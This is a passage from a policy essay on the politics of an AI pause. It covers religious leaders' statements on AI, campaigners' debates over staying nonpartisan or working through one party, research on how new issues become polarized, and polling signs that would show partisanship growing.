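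The broadest interfaith document is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican launched with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed it at Hiroshima in 2024. It encourages regulation but consists mostly of general principles, such as transparency and impartiality, that technology companies were willing to sign. In April 2026, 20 people, including six rabbis, a Catholic monsignor and two leaders of a Buddhist group, made a more specific request in a letter to the armed services committees of Congress. They asked for a law requiring a person to approve any strike on a target that AI had recommended, with possible exceptions for emergencies and missile defence. ARI (2026) also published this letter.

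| Date | Statement | On regulation | On slowing or limiting the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Rome Call | Encourages it in general terms | No request |
| June 2023 | Southern Baptist resolution | Asks leaders to regulate with care | No request |
| January 2025 | *Antiqua et nova* | Wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | No request |
| May 2025 | Evangelical letter to Trump | Asks for an advisory council | Opposes uncontrollable smarter-than-human machines, and also a slowdown |
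| November 2025 | Faith leaders' letter on state laws | Wants a federal framework and strong state laws | Does not want to halt progress |
| April 2026 | Interfaith letter on weapons | Wants human approval of lethal strikes | No request |
| May 2026 | Pope Leo's encyclical | Wants robust regulation | Wants a slowdown |
| June 2026 | Brentwood Statement | No request | No request |

Some of these positions may be changing. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist on a Vatican working group on AI, signed the November 2025 letter against halting progress. Ten months later, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, he told the journalist Gina Christian (2026), in *Experts*, that people should respect the executives' judgement because they were closest to the technology.

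Groups that campaign on AI have also helped religious leaders make their case. ARI published two of the letters, and the Future of Life Institute published the one to Trump. The institute's liaison to American religious groups also signed the letter on weapons. The clergy who signed presumably believed what they signed, but less of this activity may have started in churches than the number of letters suggests.

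### Different reasons in the two periods

In 1983 the bishops had settled teaching that applied directly to nuclear weapons. Christians had argued for centuries about killing civilians, and nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb would kill them. AI has many peaceful uses, and people disagree about whether it could threaten humanity, so most religious leaders have started their arguments from what they think makes people special. The NAE bases its position on the belief that God made people, not machines, in his image. Others write about work, truth and children. These reasons support rules about how companies use AI more clearly than a limit on how capable it becomes.

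In their statements on weapons, Leo and the interfaith signers object to letting a machine decide to kill, much as the bishops objected to weapons that could not spare civilians. Leo goes further by preferring systems whose consequences people can foresee. In their letter, the bishops similarly put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a nuclear war could stay limited. In the same way, a church could ask AI companies to prove they can control a superintelligence before they build one. Large majorities of both parties told AIPI's pollsters that they wanted such proof, so this may be the religious argument most likely to win over both.

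### Do churches bridge the parties?

Religious groups cooperate across party lines fairly well on rules that would not slow AI development. Liberty Counsel and liberal rabbis, who rarely sign the same letter to Congress, have signed one on AI. Religious leaders have begun to divide over a slowdown much as politicians have, with the pope in favour and evangelical leaders who support Trump against. The division is less clear than in Congress, because those evangelicals accept that uncontrollable AI would be dangerous and because American Catholics belong to both parties.

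In May 2026, 56 percent of Americans viewed Pope Leo favourably and 27 percent unfavourably, according to PRRI (2026), which studies religion and public opinion. But Republican Catholics who hear him contradict Trump have to choose between two people they may trust. Pope Francis put them in a similar position with his 2015 encyclical on climate change. In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) used surveys of the same people before and after the encyclical, and found that it influenced both what Catholics believed about the climate and whether they saw it as a moral issue. But Nan Li and colleagues, who also studied the encyclical, found that conservative Catholics tended to trust the pope less on climate change when his views clashed with their politics.

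Evangelical churchgoers may be easier to reach through their own ministers. In a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers, 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67 percent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent of the rest (Lifeway Research, *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Baptists (62 percent) were more concerned than Methodists (48 percent). Evangelicals are a promising audience for campaigners because white evangelicals are among the most loyal Republican voters. However, the survey question was about Christianity, so someone who dislikes the idea of a chatbot writing sermons could answer yes without wanting Congress to do anything. Also, 42 percent of Protestant pastors were using AI or experimenting with it.

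Ministers may also draw conclusions that are of little use to a campaign. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who has preached for about 50 years. Hutchinson said his congregation of about 150 was more anxious about AI than about war or the economy. He told them that "AI wants to be God" and connected it with the end times in the Book of Revelation. People who believe this are worried about AI, but if they think God has already foretold what will happen, they may see little point in asking a senator to prevent it.

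## Staying outside the parties or working through one of them

Campaigners for an AI pause have to lobby senators, and they disagree about which ones to approach. Some would seek support from every party, some would work mainly with Democrats and the left, and others would build separate organisations for the left and the right.

### Why stay outside the parties?

Pause AI's international organisation, which is separate from Pause AI US, has chosen to stay outside the political parties. It wants to reach critical mass in two to three years, which "requires a broad church", according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It therefore looks for language and allies that people across mainstream politics can accept. It demands a binding international treaty, never a halt by one country, partly so that opponents can't say its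 demand would let China win.

The clearest reason for American campaigners to seek support from both parties is that a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and even after the 2026 elections Democrats would be about 11 votes short.

A pause with support from only one party would also be less likely to last. Suppose a president imposes a pause by executive order, the other party would cancel it, and each presidential election is a coin toss. The chance that the pause survives the next two elections is:

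0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

A law would be harder to undo. If both parties wanted the pause, it would matter much less who won.

Opponents also find it harder to dismiss a cause as partisan when its supporters disagree on other issues. The forum essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares AI campaigners to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth in 2035, but who also posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real. According to the essay, campaigners should take political positions only where their goal requires it, such as on treaties and licences for AI developers.

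The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset, and proposes three rules for keeping it: organisations should endorse nobody, except perhaps on the basis of AI safety; prominent campaigners should keep their other causes to themselves; and the movement should cultivate champions on both left and right. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, another forum post, recommends annual briefings for politicians of both parties and warns against letting any group become the symbolic owner of AI safety.

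Campaigners give up little by following this advice, but it may not achieve much. The asteroid essay attributes the division over climate change partly to companies that stood to lose money and to remedies the left already liked. AI campaigners also face rich companies and want regulation, and keeping quiet about zoning would not change either fact. Opponents can question a campaign's loyalties whatever it does, as Reagan did with the Freeze while Republicans were still sponsoring it.

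A campaign that belongs to neither party can still win. Mothers Against Drunk Driving started in 1980, the same year as the Freeze, and in 1984 Reagan signed the law it wanted, which pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21. But that law didn't threaten an industry the president was relying on to beat a rival country.

### Why work through one party?

Politicians can easily ignore a popular demand that neither party has taken up. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, reports a September Politico poll that asked Americans to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Of those who answered, 62 percent said they would stop, including 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans. Wilkins thinks politicians of both parties are nonetheless too frightened of the industry to act. He goes too far when he says that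 a candidate who opposed AI would easily beat one who favoured it, because respondents were saying what they would do as developers, not how they would vote.

Pause AI's leaders agree that unorganised support has little influence. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them that she shared their position but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes want to provide that support by organising voters whom politicians can "see and count". People who prefer to work through a party doubt that this is enough, because somebody also has to put a bill to a vote.

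The majority party in Congress largely decides which bills advance. Trahan writes that safety and transparency rules like those in her original FRONTIER Act "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control. Within months she was asking for more, mainly because Democrats had won both chambers, and she called those rules "table stakes", the minimum needed to join the debate.

Competition for votes could push leaders further. AlterNet reports that Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, thinks AI is the "biggest political issue" of the 2028 elections and that Democrats are unprepared for it. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that by late October Democrats were making anxiety about AI a rallying cry for 2028. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) followed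 two weeks later. Candidates who need the same primary voters have a reason to promise more on AI than their rivals, and unions can encourage them. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) describes leaders of the AFL-CIO's 65 unions calling for significant regulation.

Some campaigners came to favour fighting the industry after Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that the bill was as moderate as anyone could ask, that AI companies fought it anyway, and that campaigners who had hoped to negotiate "were being played". The essay recommends working with unions, churches and the anti-Trump protest movement No Kings. It takes as its model a new coalition in Pittsburgh whose members include an effective altruism group, two unions of about 1,000 people each and the Pitt Democrats.

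The California veto weakens the case for relying on Democrats, because Newsom is a Democrat and Republicans in his state have little power to stop a bill.

A reader of the asteroid essay defended an alliance with the left more directly, calling the failure to form one among the "biggest missed chances in our community". The reader argued that people who had absorbed the left's suspicion of profit would not have joined AI companies believing they could make them safe. The essay's author replied in the comments that much of the left thinks AI "is a scam". People who don't believe AI works are unlikely to fear that it will become too powerful. The author also named Republicans who seem worried, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, and noted that their party will hold the presidency until after the 2028 election.

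Democrats may also take up the issue without supporting the demand. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that people can't control. Only one answered directly. Party strategists had advised Democrats running in 2026 not to antagonise pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend, according to a Financial Times report described by Futurism.

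The party's activists don't agree on a halt either. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some want a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control, and Axios notes that unions see work for their members in building data centres. CND did at least get Labour to promise what it wanted.

A law passed by one party can last. The Affordable Care Act became law in 2010 with no Republican votes and survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. But Democrats had 60 senators when they passed the main bill, and millions of people would have lost health insurance if the law had been repealed. Few people could point to a benefit from an AI pause, even if it had saved their lives.

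Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, objects to mass campaigning even by people who avoid parties. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he worries that AI policy will become politicised over jobs anyway, and that a movement would forcefully introduce "the same kind of chaos". Pause AI's answer is to make its local groups accept a common charter and to let its central team take away their right to use its name. These rules might stop a chapter from becoming a branch of the Democrats, but they can't stop Democratic politicians from adopting the slogan.

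### Separate left and right wings

Other campaigners think people should hear about AI from people who share their politics. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum post by a veteran of left-wing campaigns, recommends "supportive non-coordination". Its author has "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and doesn't want conservatives to pretend to be leftists.

The two wings could stress different dangers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may lead people to take the risk of extinction seriously. It quotes Alex McCoy, who led left-wing coalition work at the group Humans First: "These are the things that people are feeling right now." A reader replied on Transformer that this strategy could polarise the issue unless campaigners also addressed the populist right in its own terms. The reader suggested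 describing a future in which people live permanently on government payments and can't improve their lives through their own work.

Humans First initially tried to bring left-wing and conservative supporters into one organisation. The two coalitions had separate leaders, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. In March 2026, dozens of people from both sides met in a New York church hall. Exactly a month later, the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" for an "America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

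Amy Kremer, who had joined to reach conservatives, became its chair. "I know how to organize people," she says in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. She took no part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, but she had helped get the permit for the Trump rally that came before it, so few Trump supporters could mistake her for a Democrat.

Conservative opponents attacked the group instead. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien wrote that the group "poses as conservative" while using a left-wing network to set up protests against data centres. Phyllis Schlafly used much the same tactic in 1983, when she presented ordinary cooperation between Freeze groups as something hidden. Publishing donors' names would only partly answer such attacks, because campaigners can't deny a shared origin if there is one.

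A movement's right wing can still make requests that would sound partisan from anyone else. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Kremer and Steve Bannon, sent him a letter urging him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Most people in the White House favoured light regulation at the time. Four months later, Trump's accord with AI companies called for outside evaluators, though not for government approval. The hacking incidents in between are a more likely cause than the letter, but the letter had already signalled to Republicans that they could want tests and still support Trump.

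The evidence on party cues favours separate wings over a single neutral campaign, because people give more weight to messages from their own side. But the wings would have difficulty agreeing on a bill. Humans First wants communities to decide for themselves about data centres, and an America First campaign may not want a treaty. "Non-coordination" works for raising concern, but somebody trusted by both wings would have to negotiate the text of a pause.

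### What could keep the agreement or end it

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied four debates over early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that a dispute between the parties can start from how people define the problem, what remedy they choose, who speaks for it, or which existing policy area they attach it to.

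Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Criminal justice usually divides the parties, so the bill's supporters presented it as a question about how government uses AI. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, was an unlikely ally, and the bill passed unanimously.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of this early agreement was "pseudo-consensus". Both parties could accept light rules, such as telling people when AI was used to judge them, but for different reasons. Some Republicans may have liked such rules because they implied that using AI was acceptable, while some Democrats saw them as a step towards stricter ones. The parties then divided over stronger rules. The evidence is thin, because only about 2 percent of invited legislators took the survey and the case studies covered only bills that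 passed. But a pause is about the strongest rule anyone has proposed, so it is likely to divide the parties.

A Democratic bill that Republican leaders oppose would probably widen the party gap in concern about AI most. The opposing votes would give each party's supporters a clear cue, as the House climate bill did in 2009. Voters can respond quickly to such cues, as in Denmark, where they moved towards their parties' new positions within months. Democrats now control what Congress votes on, so this could happen in 2027. Republican cosponsors would make the cue less clear, so Democrats have a good reason to accept Republican changes to a bill even when they don't need Republican votes.

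Under a Democratic president, Democrats would probably become more satisfied with the government's record on AI and Republicans less so, since confidence in the government shifted in the opposite direction when Trump replaced Biden. But if that president proposed a pause and Republican leaders attacked it, the partisan gap in support for it would grow. A Republican president who asked for limits on AI would be more likely to narrow that gap, because many Republicans in Barber and Pope's experiments followed Trump even towards liberal positions.

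After a serious accident, worry would probably rise in both parties at first. Fallout from the Bikini test brought Japanese conservatives and communists into the same petition drive, and the hacking incidents of 2026 led Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Trump to ask for outside checks. That agreement might end once the parties argued over blame. Leicht says in an interview, *The political economy of AI*, that it would be "easy for Democrats to pin" a disaster on the Trump administration's light regulation and ties to technology companies. The response would also depend on whose system failed, since an accident with a Chinese model might persuade some Republicans that America needed to move faster.

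Job losses would make AI a more prominent issue, and would probably widen the gap between the parties at first. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht discusses how even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if AI agents replaced junior office workers. People with degrees now lean Democratic, so the first people to lose their jobs might mostly be Democrats, who would have a Republican president to blame. If truck drivers and warehouse workers followed, anger could spread through both parties. *The current AI strategic landscape* names job losses as the event most likely to break up existing alliances. But voters might then demand wage subsidies rather than a pause.

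If AI companies all backed one party, voters would have a partisan reason to defend or attack them. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* describes a wider movement of large technology companies towards the Republicans, and the growing party gap in OpenAI's reputation is consistent with this. But for now the companies also compete with one another in politics. The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between campaign groups mirrors the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. As long as the industry's money goes to both parties, voters will find it hard to associate the industry with either.

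Divisions within the parties could also help to preserve agreement. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that the main divide in American politics is now between cosmopolitans and populists, and that AI cuts across it. Democrats still have a populist wing around Sanders, and Republicans have one around Bannon and Hawley. Neither party's leaders can easily take a firm side on AI without upsetting part of their coalition, and an issue stays unsettled longer when leaders hesitate.

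### Signs to watch

A repeated poll question is the simplest guide, as long as the wording stays the same. Pew's question about being more concerned than excited has the longest record. AP-NORC's question about speed is closer to a pause, if the organisation asks it again. Small changes in a party gap mean little. If the margin of error on the gap is 7 points in each survey, as in Annenberg's summer poll, and the surveys question different people, the margin on the change between them is:

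√(7² + 7²) = about 10 points

The gap between the parties can be misleading on its own. The gap on speed could stay at +22 while both parties lost interest, or it could grow because Democrats became more worried and Republicans did not.

The same subtraction works for roll-call votes, using the percentage of each party's members who voted yes. The result is about +8 for the 1963 test ban treaty, about +90 for the wider ban the Senate rejected in 1999, and +2 for the 2025 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The next vote on a bill that could slow AI development will be a better test.

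The warning levels below are rough judgements.

| Sign | Latest figure | Warning that the cause is becoming partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on being more concerned than excited (Pew) | +1 in June 2025 | Above +10 in two surveys running |
| Republicans who say AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 54 percent in September 2026 | Below 50 percent while the Democratic figure holds steady |
| Gap in roll-call votes | +2 in July 2025 | Above +50 on a bill that could slow development |
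| Republican lead sponsors of the SAFE AI Act | One of three in December 2026 | None when its sponsors formally introduce it |
| Possible 2028 candidates who support a halt | One direct answer from nearly 20 Democrats, in Axios | Several Democrats say yes and every leading Republican says no |

It is useful to count a bill's sponsors because a divisive bill may never reach a vote. Reporters could also ask Republican candidates the question about a halt, since a list of only Democrats can't show whether the parties differ.

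Pollsters could detect a party gap earlier by publishing it separately for people who follow politics closely. If Zaller's model is right, the gap should appear among them first.
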